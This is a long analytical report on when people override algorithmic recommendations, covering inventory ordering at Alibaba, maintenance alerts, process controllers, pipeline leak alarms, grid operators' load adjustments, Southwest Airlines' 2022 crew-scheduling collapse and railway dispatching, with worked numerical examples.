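Wang and colleagues suggest that managers turned away from the software partly because nobody had time to explain it. Staff were ill or dealing with emergencies, and the developers who could have trained them or improved the rule were just as busy. The researchers propose this as a theory for others to test.

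### Alibaba's buyers

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had always let its buyers ignore its algorithms' recommendations. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system under which some buyers could no longer override the algorithm's order. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the company began using the system in April 2020 at the Shanghai location of its supermarket chain, Freshippo. From August 2020 to November 2021, it ran a larger competition between human buyers and algorithms at its online store, Tmall Mart.

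The algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many decisions, usually in simulation, and learns which ones lead to good results. The simpler version used data such as page views and social media trends to decide what to order. The more advanced one also learned how suppliers respond to an order, including how long they take to deliver and what share of the order they fill.

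Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms reduced both stockouts and inventory compared with human buyers. The algorithms did best on slow-moving products, such as toilet brushes, which buyers had little time to think about when each might manage thousands of products. Algorithms eventually took over all slow-moving products, which reduced each buyer's load by 70%.

During lockdowns, buyers placed unusually large orders, and their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that this was mainly because large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer wanted stock. He said the advanced algorithm could estimate, for example, that doubling an order might lengthen the delivery time by 30% and reduce the share delivered by 20%.

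With those figures, a buyer can run out by ordering too much. Suppose there are 100 units left and customers buy 10 a day. An order for 100 would normally arrive after ten days, just as stock runs out. A nervous buyer orders 200 instead. The delivery now takes 13 days and contains 160 units, so the product is out of stock for three days before a 16-day supply arrives. If the buyer responds by ordering even more next time, the delay may grow.

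Large orders also mislead the supplier, who sees retailers' orders but not what shoppers buy. The supplier may increase production to meet demand that does not exist. Supply-chain researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in shoppers' purchases cause swings in orders that grow at each step up the chain. Liu and colleagues observed it among the human buyers during lockdowns.

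Ordering more than it needs can still make sense for a retailer. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 units for ten retailers who need 120 each, and divides them in proportion to orders. If everyone orders 120, everyone gets 100. If one retailer orders 148 while the others order 120, it gets about the 120 it needs and the others get about 98. But if all ten double their orders to 240, they each get 100 again, and the supplier believes that demand is 2,400. A buyer who expects the others to inflate their orders therefore has some reason to do the same. An algorithm that has learned from smaller orders arriving sooner might still order less, provided that suppliers do treat small orders better.

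The lockdown result has another possible explanation. Buyers tend to order most heavily when a product is about to run out. If the products that human buyers managed were the ones customers were rushing to get, those products would have had larger orders and more stockouts no matter who placed the orders. This is a serious possibility because the buyers concentrated on top-selling products and the algorithms handled the slow-selling ones.

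Alibaba's evidence that the algorithms succeeded in a crisis is limited. The reductions in stockouts and inventory are general results, and the Tmall competition included many ordinary weeks as well as partial and intermittent lockdowns. The test also began after the worst of China's first wave. The only evidence specific to lockdowns is that buyers ordered in panic and that the algorithms could recognise that suppliers were behaving differently.

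For goods with $10 million in daily sales, the researchers estimated a gain of $19 million a year from the simpler algorithm and $31 million from the advanced one, or about 0.5% and 0.8% of annual sales. These are also not estimates of what the algorithms saved in a lockdown. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

The advanced algorithm had an advantage because it modeled how suppliers respond, which ordinary replenishment software doesn't do. A retailer whose software assumes that every order arrives in full after ten days can't expect the same result from requiring buyers to follow its recommendations. Its buyers might also do better if they saw a chart of how delivery times had changed with order size that week. Alibaba's comparison doesn't show how much of the buyers' disadvantage came from panic and how much from lack of information.

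### Delivery plans in 341 stores

Berendes, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2024) studied overrides of delivery plans at 341 grocery stores of a large European retailer. An algorithm recommended how often to deliver to each store and in what pattern, and people could change both. More frequent deliveries help a store cope with surprises but take more driving and unloading. The researchers therefore asked how overrides affected the trade-off between resilience (here, keeping up supply when conditions change) and efficiency.

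Overrides tended to make the trade-off worse, but they helped to reduce it where the organisation had a lot of experience and the products were highly differentiated. This may be because experienced teams know which of their many products can wait for the next truck. But experience was not randomly assigned to stores, and experienced stores may also have steadier staff or better stockrooms.

The study offers little guidance for the first days of a lockdown or a port closure, because delivery frequency and pattern are strategic supply decisions rather than emergency ones. If an experienced team's advantage comes from knowing the store's routine, a severe disruption might make much of that knowledge irrelevant.

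### Overrides that changed what was possible

The best accounts of people helping after a shock involve decisions that the software could not have recommended. In late January 2020, as people in China stayed indoors, Freshippo's online orders for fruit soared and it had too little to sell. The Star's *How Alibaba's Freshippo adapted to keep delivering in virus-hit China* (2020) reports that the company had staff open boxes of fruit packed as Lunar New Year gifts and sell the contents individually, so that more customers could have some. An ordering algorithm that treats a gift box and a loose apple as separate products can change how much of each to order, but it cannot recommend opening the boxes to sell the fruit inside.

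Supply Chain Movement, a trade publication, describes companies that manually overrode their software to reroute orders, for example to use spare capacity in factories that did not normally serve a particular market. This override removed a restriction that had made sense in normal times. If a planning program allows only the Polish factory to supply Germany, it will never use an idle factory in Spain, no matter how much data it has about German demand.

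These overrides probably helped, since otherwise fruit would have stayed in gift boxes and a factory would have sat idle while customers went without. But neither account measures the gain. Breaking up a gift box loses the premium customers would have paid for it, and rerouting an order adds transport costs. Journalists are also more likely to hear about improvisations that worked than ones that failed. And Freshippo's decision came from the company, so it is stronger evidence for human judgement at head office than for letting each store manager override the algorithm.

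The 2026 ordering experiment comes closest to measuring a gain from human judgement after a sudden change. Participants improved on a language model that sometimes overlooked lost orders, but they faced an invented supply problem and had no real customers or suppliers.

Reports of algorithms' success need the same scrutiny. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) says that AI-based planning helped JD.com increase its in-stock rate for essential products by 50% in February 2020. If that is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90%. But supply and demand were changing quickly that month, and people were presumably working hard on the same shortages. Without a comparison with similar products or warehouses that lacked the system, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the software.

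### Algorithms that adapt sooner

Some overrides only compensate for software that adjusts too slowly, and a company can often reduce the need for them by making the software adjust faster. The online grocer could have achieved a large part of the simulated improvement by changing one equation, replacing the 30-day rule with exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing also needs less data, because it stores only the latest estimate. Once the disruption ends, it lowers the safety stock automatically, which a manager would have to remember to do.

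*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* also discusses software that detects unusual demand in real time, before panic buying peaks. If a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a day with a standard deviation of 10, sales of 160 by lunchtime are already six standard deviations above a full day's average. The software can raise an alarm that afternoon, well before the surge would show up clearly in a monthly average. A manager still has to find out why sales rose, which can be done by asking the cashier. The shop needs no extra stock if a nearby school has just bought its annual supply, but it may need a limit of two packs per customer if the government has announced a lockdown.

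A more flexible algorithm can adapt to more kinds of change, but it can also make stranger mistakes. Columbia Business School reports that many AI inventory systems make counterintuitive decisions and perform unreliably once companies start using them. When Alibaba extended its learned ordering rules, *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added restrictions based on classical inventory theory. Under a *base-stock* policy, each order brings the total stock on hand and on order up to a target level. If the target is 500 units and 320 are on hand or on order, the company orders 180. With this structure built in, the program learns sensible targets more quickly and has less freedom to place bizarre orders.

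A target is also easier for people to check than an order quantity. Suppose the program raises its target from 500 to 2,000 during a lockdown. A buyer can judge whether four times the usual stock makes sense, whereas an order of 1,680 might look odd or reasonable depending on what is already on its way.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), by October 2025 the system was managing replenishment for all of Tmall's products, more than 100,000 in about 20 main warehouses. It held less inventory than Alibaba's previous, well-tuned system with the same level of service. Before deployment, Alibaba had tested the method on 55,000 ninety-day histories from its own data.

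These results are impressive for normal operation, and they weaken the earlier conclusion that algorithms suit mainly slow-moving goods. They do not show how the system would handle a shock unlike anything in those histories. A base-stock structure prevents some absurd orders, but the target can still be wrong. If a port closes and the histories include no complete halt in deliveries, the program may keep ordering from the same supplier to reach its target. A buyer who knows about the closure would have to enter the new delivery time or find another supplier.

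## Stopping or running expensive equipment on an algorithm's advice

A factory that runs a failing compressor for one more day may lose it, while a shop that orders too many apples this week can order fewer next week. Managers in manufacturing, energy, oil and gas, and mining therefore worry about an algorithm's worst mistakes at least as much as its usual performance. Stopping equipment is also expensive, because an idle production line or a closed pipeline earns nothing.

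Serious failures are also rare, which makes them hard to predict. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied trucks that had an engine breakdown in about 1.5% of weeks and on fewer than 0.25% of days. They analysed the data by week because most prediction algorithms perform poorly when one outcome is so uncommon. A power station may have run its main turbine for twenty years without a failure, which leaves an algorithm with no failures to learn from.

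Someone also has to answer for the result. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes software that leaves the final decision to the engineer in charge, who can correct unsuitable recommendations. The software then trains further on those corrections. The maintenance adviser in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also did not trigger any action automatically.

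This makes responsibility clear, but it does not improve the engineer's decisions. If managers blame an engineer for every breakdown and never for an unnecessary repair, the engineer has a reason to repair too much. Harris and Yellen suggest that software might reduce this problem, because a technician who leaves a truck alone can point out that there was no alert.

### Accurate on average, unreliable when it matters

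Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, ask whether more accurate predictions necessarily lead to better maintenance decisions. A simple example shows that they don't. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 machines will fail this month. A program that always predicts "no failure" is correct for 99% of the machines but useless, because it catches none of the failures. A second program catches 9 of the 10 failures but raises a false alarm for 5% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 50 of them. It is correct for only 95% of the machines but is far more valuable.

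The share of failures that a program catches can also be misleading. Suppose nine of the ten failures would cost 500,000 each and the tenth, a burst pressure vessel, would cost 20 million. Two programs could each catch nine of the ten, but one that misses a failure at random would leave an average loss of 2.45 million, while one that always misses the pressure vessel would leave a loss of 20 million. A manager should therefore ask which failures a program misses, although there may be too few cases of the rarest and worst kinds to tell.

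### What an alarm is worth

The second program raises 58.5 alarms a month on average, of which 9, or about 15%, are true. If a failure costs 500,000 and acting on a true alarm prevents it, acting on an alarm avoids about 77,000 in failure costs on average. That justifies a 20,000 inspection, even though it will usually find nothing wrong, but not a 100,000 shutdown.

This is the general rule for overriding, applied to a choice between stopping and running. Harris and Yellen write it as a ratio:

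act if chance of failure > cost of acting / cost of failure

| Cost of a failure | Inspect if the chance exceeds | Shut down if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | Never worthwhile |
| 500,000 | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 20,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If a failure would cost 1 million, the same alarm justifies a shutdown. A manager who ignores it needs better evidence than before, because the chance of failure would have to be below 10%, instead of 20%, to justify keeping the equipment running.

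The opposite override, stopping a machine that the software would leave running, is easier to justify when failure is expensive. The roughly 940 machines without an alarm include the one failure that the program missed, so each has about a 0.1% chance of failing. If a failure costs 500,000, inspecting one of these machines at random saves about 530 on average and costs 20,000. But if an operator notices a vibration that raises the chance to 5%, the inspection saves 25,000 on average, and the operator should override the advice to keep running. A high cost of failure is a reason to obey some warnings and to stop some machines that have none, but it doesn't give managers a general reason to trust their own judgement over the software's.

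Operators can often inspect a machine before deciding whether to stop it. If the company inspects first and shuts down only the machines with a confirmed fault, it spends 1.17 million on inspections and 900,000 on nine shutdowns, and prevents losses of 4.5 million. Shutting down after every alarm would cost 5.85 million. Inspecting first works only if the machine can safely run until the inspector arrives.

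### Technicians who ignored most alerts

The best field evidence on maintenance comes from Harris and Yellen's study of about 700 heavy trucks owned by an American consumer-goods company. Several hundred technicians decided when to repair the engines, and each typically looked after 30 to 60 trucks. Each truck produced about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes a day, far more than anyone could follow. In March 2020 the company bought software that turned these data into alerts about problems such as overheating. The researchers compared the six months before the purchase with a 20-month period that began a year later.

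High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of weeks without a breakdown. Because breakdowns are rare, only about one alert in seven came before a breakdown. The alerts may have been more accurate than that, since a correct alert looks like a false alarm if a repair prevents the breakdown.

Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. The software predicted breakdowns and left technicians to decide whether a repair was worthwhile, so the other cases were not all overrides in the strict sense. Waiting was not always a mistake either. If one alert in seven is true and a breakdown costs $5,000, a repair is worth up to about $700, so a technician should go ahead with a $400 repair but wait if it would cost $1,000. The software did not consider repair costs, so Harris and Yellen argue that technicians should use their discretion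 even if the alerts make the best possible use of the sensor data.

The alerts changed what technicians did. Before the company had the software, technicians were already 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair a truck in a week when its data would have triggered an alert than in the previous week. With the software, the increase was 26.3 points. Yet the frequency of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly.

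The pandemic may have hidden an improvement from the software, because the average repair bill rose by about a fifth and the workshops had more unfinished jobs. Harris and Yellen therefore estimated a model of the technicians' decisions and used it to simulate the software's effect with costs held at their earlier level. In the simulation, the software saved $240 per truck a year if a breakdown cost $5,000, and $480 if it cost $10,000. At the lower breakdown cost, technicians spent about $300 less on repairs, while breakdowns cost about $60 more. Most of the software's value came from showing technicians which trucks they could leave alone, although the company had bought it to find trucks at high risk.

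These savings depend on the assumption that the sensor data and maintenance records contain everything relevant that a technician knows about the risk of a breakdown. That is plausible for a modern truck, but it excludes knowledge such as a driver's report of a new noise. The study therefore cannot show whether overrides based on such knowledge helped. It also has no group of trucks on which technicians had to follow the alerts, and it covers only one company.

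It does suggest that a disruption can affect the two halves of the decision differently. A lockdown does not change how an overheating engine fails, so the alerts could remain informative, apparently without any retraining. But parts became harder to get. In the model, the average risk at which a repair became worthwhile rose from 9.1% to 11.5%, and it varied more from case to case. A rule requiring a repair after every alert would have sent some trucks to workshops that had no parts for them.

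In maintenance, following a recommendation hides whether it was right, whereas Amazon's planners lost that information when they overrode their staffing software. If a technician replaces a part because of an alert, nobody finds out whether the part would have failed, as they would have if the truck had stayed on the road with it. A company that wants to learn from the alerts it follows therefore has to examine the parts it removes.

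No published trial appears to have used random assignment to test what happens when maintenance staff lose the right to refuse an alert. Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017), in *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors*, noted that much of the research on predictive maintenance had focused on the technology. The interviews with six experts in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* can help explain why people accept or distrust predictive maintenance software, but they don't show whether rejecting its advice led to more breakdowns.

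### Operators who switch the controller off

In many refineries and chemical plants, the software acts unless an operator stops it. *Advanced process control* predicts how temperatures, flows and pressures affect one another and adjusts them together, typically every minute. It makes money by keeping the process steady enough to run close to its limits. Suppose a product may contain at most 5% of an impurity, and purer product costs more to make. If the impurity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points under manual control, an operator must aim for 4% to stay two standard deviations below the limit. If the software reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points, it can aim for 4.6%.

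Operators can override the controller by switching it off or, less visibly, by narrowing the range in which it may act. In *Switching off*, Boder recalls visiting a refinery as a control engineer to find out why a large optimisation program had been off for some time. Over the years, the operators had tightened so many limits that the program had nothing left to adjust. They had gradually disabled it, apparently without realising, although it looked like a software failure.

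Some of the other reasons Boder gives are good. The software may leave out a limit that operators know is important, or its model may no longer fit a plant that now runs at a different rate. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* says that operators start overriding the software when poorly maintained sensors feed it bad data, and eventually switch it off. These steps may protect the plant in the short term, but the lasting remedy is to fix the sensors.

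Operators also switch controllers off for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. Boder has seen them do it because they missed the training, or because they liked running the plant themselves. When one part of a large controller works badly, they tend to switch off all of it. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* adds that operators sometimes disable the software after an incident it did not cause.

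The available figures are old and come from the trade press. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey in which these controllers were running 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants in which they were running 77% of the time. At 77%, a controller is off for about 84 days a year. Control Global reports that companies turn off about 65% of projects in the second and third years if they do not regularly maintain the models.

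None of these figures is an override rate. A controller may be off for repairs, and some companies switched theirs off for a week at a time to keep operators in practice, according to Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*. A controller can also count as running while tight limits prevent it from doing anything useful, as in Boder's refinery. More importantly, the figures do not show whether plants did better or worse after operators switched the controller off than they would have with it on. Oil & Gas Journal says that such systems commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, but outdated models could explain much of that loss even if operators never switched the systems off.

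Boder describes a partial form of enforcement that few plants use. Operators can still switch the controller off and change a few essential limits, but the other limits are locked. This stops operators from disabling the controller gradually. An operator who objects has to switch it off completely, which forces the engineers to deal with the complaint. However, skilled operators can no longer make useful adjustments to the locked limits. Boder thinks the choice of whether to lock them depends on the site and its operators, but he gives no results from plants that have tried either approach.

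### Leak alarms that nobody believed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated several oil spills in which controllers overrode a warning or doubted their data. *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes one off Huntington Beach, California. The pipeline's controllers received a leak alarm at 16:10 on 1 October 2021 and decided it was false. Over the next 13 hours they shut down and restarted the pipeline seven times while they looked for the cause of the alarms, and stopped it for good only at 06:04 the next morning. About 588 barrels of oil escaped, and damage was estimated at $160 million.

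The NTSB found that the spill would have been much smaller if the controllers had followed company procedure and shut down and isolated the pipeline. It blamed insufficient training, but the controllers also had reasons to doubt the leak detection system. Water had built up in the pipe, there had been frequent earlier alarms about lost communication, and the system gave the wrong location for the leak it had correctly detected. Upstream's *Amplify Energy cites faulty leak detection system for delayed response* (2021) reports that the pipeline's owner, Amplify Energy, blamed faulty readings from the system.

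Repeated alarms are evidence of a leak only if a real leak is more likely than a fault to set the alarm off again. Suppose the controllers start with a 1% chance of a leak, and each repeat is 1.8 times as likely with a leak as without one. After seven repeats, the chance of a leak is about 38%. If a broken sensor would have set off the alarm every time, the chance is still 1%. The controllers needed a check that did not depend on the same system. The crew of a boat saw the oil at 08:09, two hours after the final shutdown. Restarting the pipeline to test the alarm pumped more oil out through the leak.

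Earlier harmless events may also have misled controllers at the Canadian company Enbridge, whose pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. They interpreted the alarms as column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the same line had had three such events in the previous 12 months. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, the two restarts after the first alarm pumped out another 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the oil spilled.

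In both cases, the controllers seem to have judged the new alarms by earlier ones, much as a forecasting program relies on last year's sales.

The accident reports can't show how often controllers are right to dismiss an alarm, because the NTSB investigates cases where oil escaped. A pipeline expert, Kuprewicz, told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. If so, a controller who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time. But if ignoring a real leak adds $80 million to the damage, dismissing an alarm adds $800,000 on average, and the controller should stop the pipeline whenever a shutdown costs less than that.

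### Getting people to respond to true alarms

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence from health care and systems monitoring that frequent false alarms cause people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. This is called the "cry wolf" effect. In laboratory experiments, many people respond to alarms at about the rate at which past alarms have proved true. With the 1,000 machines, an engineer who did this would inspect 15% of the alarms. If the engineer could not tell true alarms from false ones, those inspections would catch only one or two of the nine failures, and the monthly saving would fall from 3.33 million to about 0.5 million.

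A less sensitive alarm can therefore work better. Suppose a stricter setting catches only seven of the ten failures but gives just 10 false alarms. If engineers inspect every machine with an alarm, the company saves 3.16 million, slightly less than under the original setting. But if the original setting leads engineers to ignore even one alarm in ten at random, it saves only 3.0 million, less than the stricter setting. This holds only if the three missed failures cost about the same as the others, so an alarm for a burst pressure vessel may have to stay sensitive.

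Another option is to separate strong warnings from weak ones. The trucking company labelled its alerts as high or medium severity, and the high-severity alerts predicted breakdowns much better. A high-severity alert raised the chance of a repair in the same week by 18 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a medium-severity alert. Technicians evidently treated the two kinds differently, though Harris and Yellen had no comparison group that received only one kind.

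Companies can also adjust an alarm after each mistake. A practitioner quoted by BIC Magazine said his team investigated failures and sometimes found that they had no model for the fault, or that the model's limits were too loose. In 2023, a pipeline spilled about 1.1 million gallons in the Gulf of Mexico. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* reports that the existing system had shown signs of the leak without raising an alarm, and that a controller who doubted the data had let more than 11 hours pass. After the spill, the pipeline's owner added an alarm with limits based on past flow, as well as new procedures and training. These remedies are sensible, but there are no figures on whether they have made controllers respond faster.

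In 1991, Enbridge's controllers pumped oil into a ruptured pipe for more than an hour because they blamed the alarms on column separation and faulty instruments. The company then required controllers to shut down a line if they could not explain its readings within ten minutes. But according to The Tyee (2012), a regional manager who knew why the rule existed allowed another restart during the 2010 spill. The rule offered little protection as long as a manager who shared the controllers' doubts could waive it by phone.

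## Overrides on power grids, in airlines and on railways

On a power grid, in an airline or on a railway, one person's override changes what everyone else can do, because they all draw on the same spare generators, crews or track. A pipeline controller who dismisses an alarm, by contrast, affects one pipeline. People who run grids, airlines and railways often have only minutes to decide, and pilots on a collision course have seconds.

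### Adding demand to the forecast

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid with market software. Generators offer power at various prices, and the software picks the cheapest combination that meets the forecast demand, or load, without overloading the lines. The most expensive offer accepted sets the price. CAISO runs versions of this calculation a day ahead, an hour ahead, every 15 minutes and every five minutes.

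Operators usually override the resulting schedule by changing the forecast, a practice known as *load conformance* or load biasing. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and generators offer 900 MW at $30, another 300 MW at $50 and the rest at $90, so the price is $50. If an operator adds 250 MW to the forecast, the software has to schedule some of the $90 power, so the price rises to $90 and another plant runs. The software still chooses which plants supply the power.

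CAISO defended the practice in its *Tariff Amendment to Enhance Detail on Load Forecast Conformance* (2018) as a way to meet national reliability requirements, and said that all similar grid operators do the same. Powerex (2019), a Canadian power trader that sells into the market, agreed that operators need this right because the automated inputs sometimes lack the best available information. For example, a solar farm may be producing less than scheduled. Operators also add load to the forecast to keep spare plants ready to raise output quickly, especially in the evening, when solar power fades while demand is still high.

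The best statistics come from CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, in its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Between 6 and 7 p.m., operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the 15-minute market but only 430 MW in the five-minute market. No other area in the western market adjusted its 15-minute forecast as much or as often. The practice grew sharply in 2017. The largest average evening adjustment was about 400 MW lower in 2025 than in the two years before, while the largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025.

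Random forecast errors would roughly cancel over a year, so they probably do not explain an average adjustment of 1,400 MW. If the forecast were too low every evening, operators would probably need a similar correction in both markets. Most of the 970 MW difference therefore looks like a reserve. The 15-minute market brings in plants and imports for load that operators do not fully expect, and the five-minute market then runs them below that level, which leaves them room to increase. The larger adjustment also helps raise prices in the 15-minute market above those in the five-minute market.

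The adjustments are partly meant to create flexibility, but how much they add is less clear. CAISO's own *Analysis for RSEE Phase 1B* found that they used up more of the flexibility of California's own plants than the state could gain through imports from the shared western market, though some of those plants may regain flexibility when the five-minute market lowers their output.

Operators did respond to real disruptions. In 2025 their largest midday adjustments, of 2,500 MW or more, came mostly on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May. This suggests that operators were using current information, but it does not show that they chose the right amount, because nobody knows whether the grid would also have stayed up with half the adjustment.

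Operators can also bypass the market and order a particular plant to run, which CAISO calls *exceptional dispatch*. These orders accounted for only 0.41% of the energy in 2025, up from 0.34% the year before. About 28% of that energy came from plants whose offers were low enough that the market would probably have used them anyway. For energy that the market would have rejected as too expensive, the main reason operators logged was testing plants, mostly new ones. The share that reflects disagreement with the software about what the grid needed is therefore smaller than 0.41%.

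### Limits and formulas for operators' caution

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring (2018) called the manual adjustments "relatively imprecise", and CAISO limits how much they can distort prices. When the software cannot find enough power, it normally sets a penalty price of $1,000 per megawatt-hour. If an operator has added 500 MW and the software is 200 MW short, the adjustment caused the shortage, because there would otherwise have been 300 MW to spare. A *limiter* then sets the price at the highest offer in use instead of the penalty. Operators can still make adjustments, but customers do not pay a scarcity price for shortages the adjustments cause.

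In 2023 CAISO tried a formula for another adjustment, which operators make after the day-ahead market to decide how many extra plants should be available. According to CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring Update* (2024), a pilot programme cut these adjustments in May. At the end of June CAISO switched to a regression that estimated how far real-time needs might exceed the day-ahead forecast, aiming to cover 97.5% of cases, and the adjustments jumped to very high levels. They fell after operators changed the method again on 21 December.

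Under the earlier rule for order quantities, a 97.5% target is right if being a megawatt short costs 39 times as much as having one too many. That may be true on the hottest evening of the year. On a mild day, when CAISO can easily buy more power at short notice, the ratio should be much lower. In 2025 the adjustments targeted the 97.5% level on only 4% of days, or about 15 days, according to CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring. The regression may have estimated uncertainty well, but it did not account for how cheaply a shortage could be fixed.

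A permanent evening adjustment also suggests that something is missing from the software. In its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), CAISO said that improvements to its market processes had reduced its use of load conformance and lowered costs. The monitor's figures confirm the evening reduction but not how much money it saved, because fuel prices, storage and the weather were also changing.

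### Two operators and the same spare power

A grid operator who adds load as a precaution may take power that a neighbour needs. Powerex (2022) argued that California's adjustments sometimes used up all available supply in the western market and caused price spikes in several neighbouring areas. It pointed to 7–9 September 2021, when California's operators made large adjustments. Powerex has a commercial interest in the market's rules, and three days are a small sample. Operators also add the most load when power is scarce, so the scarcity could have caused both the adjustments and the high prices.

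The mechanism is still plausible, even when every operator decides reasonably. Suppose two neighbouring areas each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 200 MW, and each operator adds 400 MW to cover two standard deviations. Together they reserve 800 MW. If the errors are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of only 283 MW, so 566 MW would cover two standard deviations for the two areas together. If the region has only 600 MW to spare, the two overrides create a shortage that a joint calculation would have avoided.

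Part of the remedy is to show each operator the other's adjustment before either decides. Treating the errors in the two forecasts as independent is also an assumption. A heat wave across the whole West would make both forecasts too low at once, and the areas might then really need close to 800 MW.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Changing an input works only if somebody can keep the inputs up to date. Southwest Airlines lost that ability during a winter storm. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* reports that the airline cancelled more than 16,700 flights and stranded 2 million passengers as a result, and the Butler Eagle's *Southwest to describe overwhelmed scheduling system in Senate hearing* puts the cost to the company at over $1 billion.

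Southwest's fullest account is the Senate testimony of its chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. From 21 December, the storm almost shut down Denver and Chicago Midway, the home bases of a quarter of the airline's flight crews. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, so when a crew cannot start the first flight, the later ones have no crew either, even between cities with perfect weather.

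Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As communication between its control centres broke down, it began cancelling them late and a few at a time, and each cancellation changed more crew schedules. Staff could not record the changes fast enough. The software kept running, but it could not reassign crews without knowing their current assignments. It also had no function for repairing a large backlog of broken crew sequences, so schedulers had to work out by hand which crews could take which flights. According to a cockpit message in the pilots' union's evidence, quoted by KSL, scheduling was so far behind that staff were not allowed to walk over and talk to the schedulers.

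A small shortfall in speed is enough to cause this. If schedulers can process 100 changes an hour and 120 arrive, the backlog reaches 480 after a day, and a new change waits almost five hours before anyone enters it. By then the crew may have run out of legal working hours, which creates another change. Adding 10% more schedulers would only halve the backlog's growth. Crew assignments also depend on one another, because a crew sent to one flight is no longer available for the next. Ten uncrewed flights form 45 pairs that might need the same crew, and 1,000 form almost half a million.

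On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days so that it could move crews and aircraft into position. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. The storm had also passed by then, so the cancellations may not fully explain the recovery. Like the planners who put an idle factory to use, Southwest's managers changed the problem instead of searching for a better solution to it. In the invented example, cutting the flow of changes by two-thirds, to 40 an hour, would let the same schedulers clear the backlog of 480 in eight hours. This arithmetic suggests that an earlier cut could have been shorter.

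Bad software alone does not explain the failure. The pilots' union, SWAPA, told the Senate that other airlines used the same crew-scheduling tool, known at Southwest as SkySolver, in the same storm without trouble. It blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and its patchwork of systems. Management and the union each had reasons to favor their own account, but they agree that the system could not handle a large number of late cancellations. A single incident cannot show how often manual rescheduling fails, and Southwest's schedulers may well have repaired hundreds of smaller disruptions by hand that never came before the Senate.

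### Why a good decision by a train dispatcher can block the line

Railway dispatchers face a smaller version of the same problem every day. When a train runs late, rescheduling software predicts when each train will reach each shared section of track and recommends an order that keeps total delay low. The dispatcher may have information the software lacks.

In a simple example, a passenger train is waiting at one end of a single-track section and a freight train at the other. The passenger train needs five minutes to get through and the freight train 12, so the software recommends sending the passenger train first. Then the passenger train's driver calls to report a jammed door that will take ten minutes to fix. If the dispatcher follows the recommendation, the freight train waits 15 minutes. If the dispatcher sends the freight train straight away, it does not wait, and the passenger train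 loses only two minutes beyond the repair time, so the override saves 13 minutes in total.

But the next dispatcher down the line may be holding a regional train so that the passenger train can go ahead of it. Unless somebody tells the second dispatcher, the regional train will wait 12 minutes for nothing. The first dispatcher can avoid this by entering the ten-minute delay in the software, which can then change the order of the trains everywhere. The freight train would still go first, without an override.

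Two overrides that would each be harmless alone can also do harm together. Suppose a station in the middle of a single-track line has two tracks, and an eastbound train is waiting on one of them. One dispatcher sends a second eastbound train into the other track, which would be safe alone because the first train could leave to make room. Meanwhile, the dispatcher on the far side sends a westbound train towards the station, which would be safe alone because that train could use the empty track. Together, the two decisions fill the station and leave the westbound train blocking the only way out for both eastbound trains. The signals prevent a collision, but no train can move forward until one backs up.

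These examples are invented, so they do not show how often dispatchers' overrides help. To find out, a railway could replay its traffic as if dispatchers had followed the recommendations, but it would have to count the delay to all trains for several hours after each decision. Counting only the train the dispatcher was looking at would make almost any override look good, because dispatchers choose overrides that help that train.

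### Climb or descend

Collision avoidance is the strongest case for following an algorithm's recommendations. Most large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to estimate whether they will come too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the rate as one query every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. TCAS first warns the crew about the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

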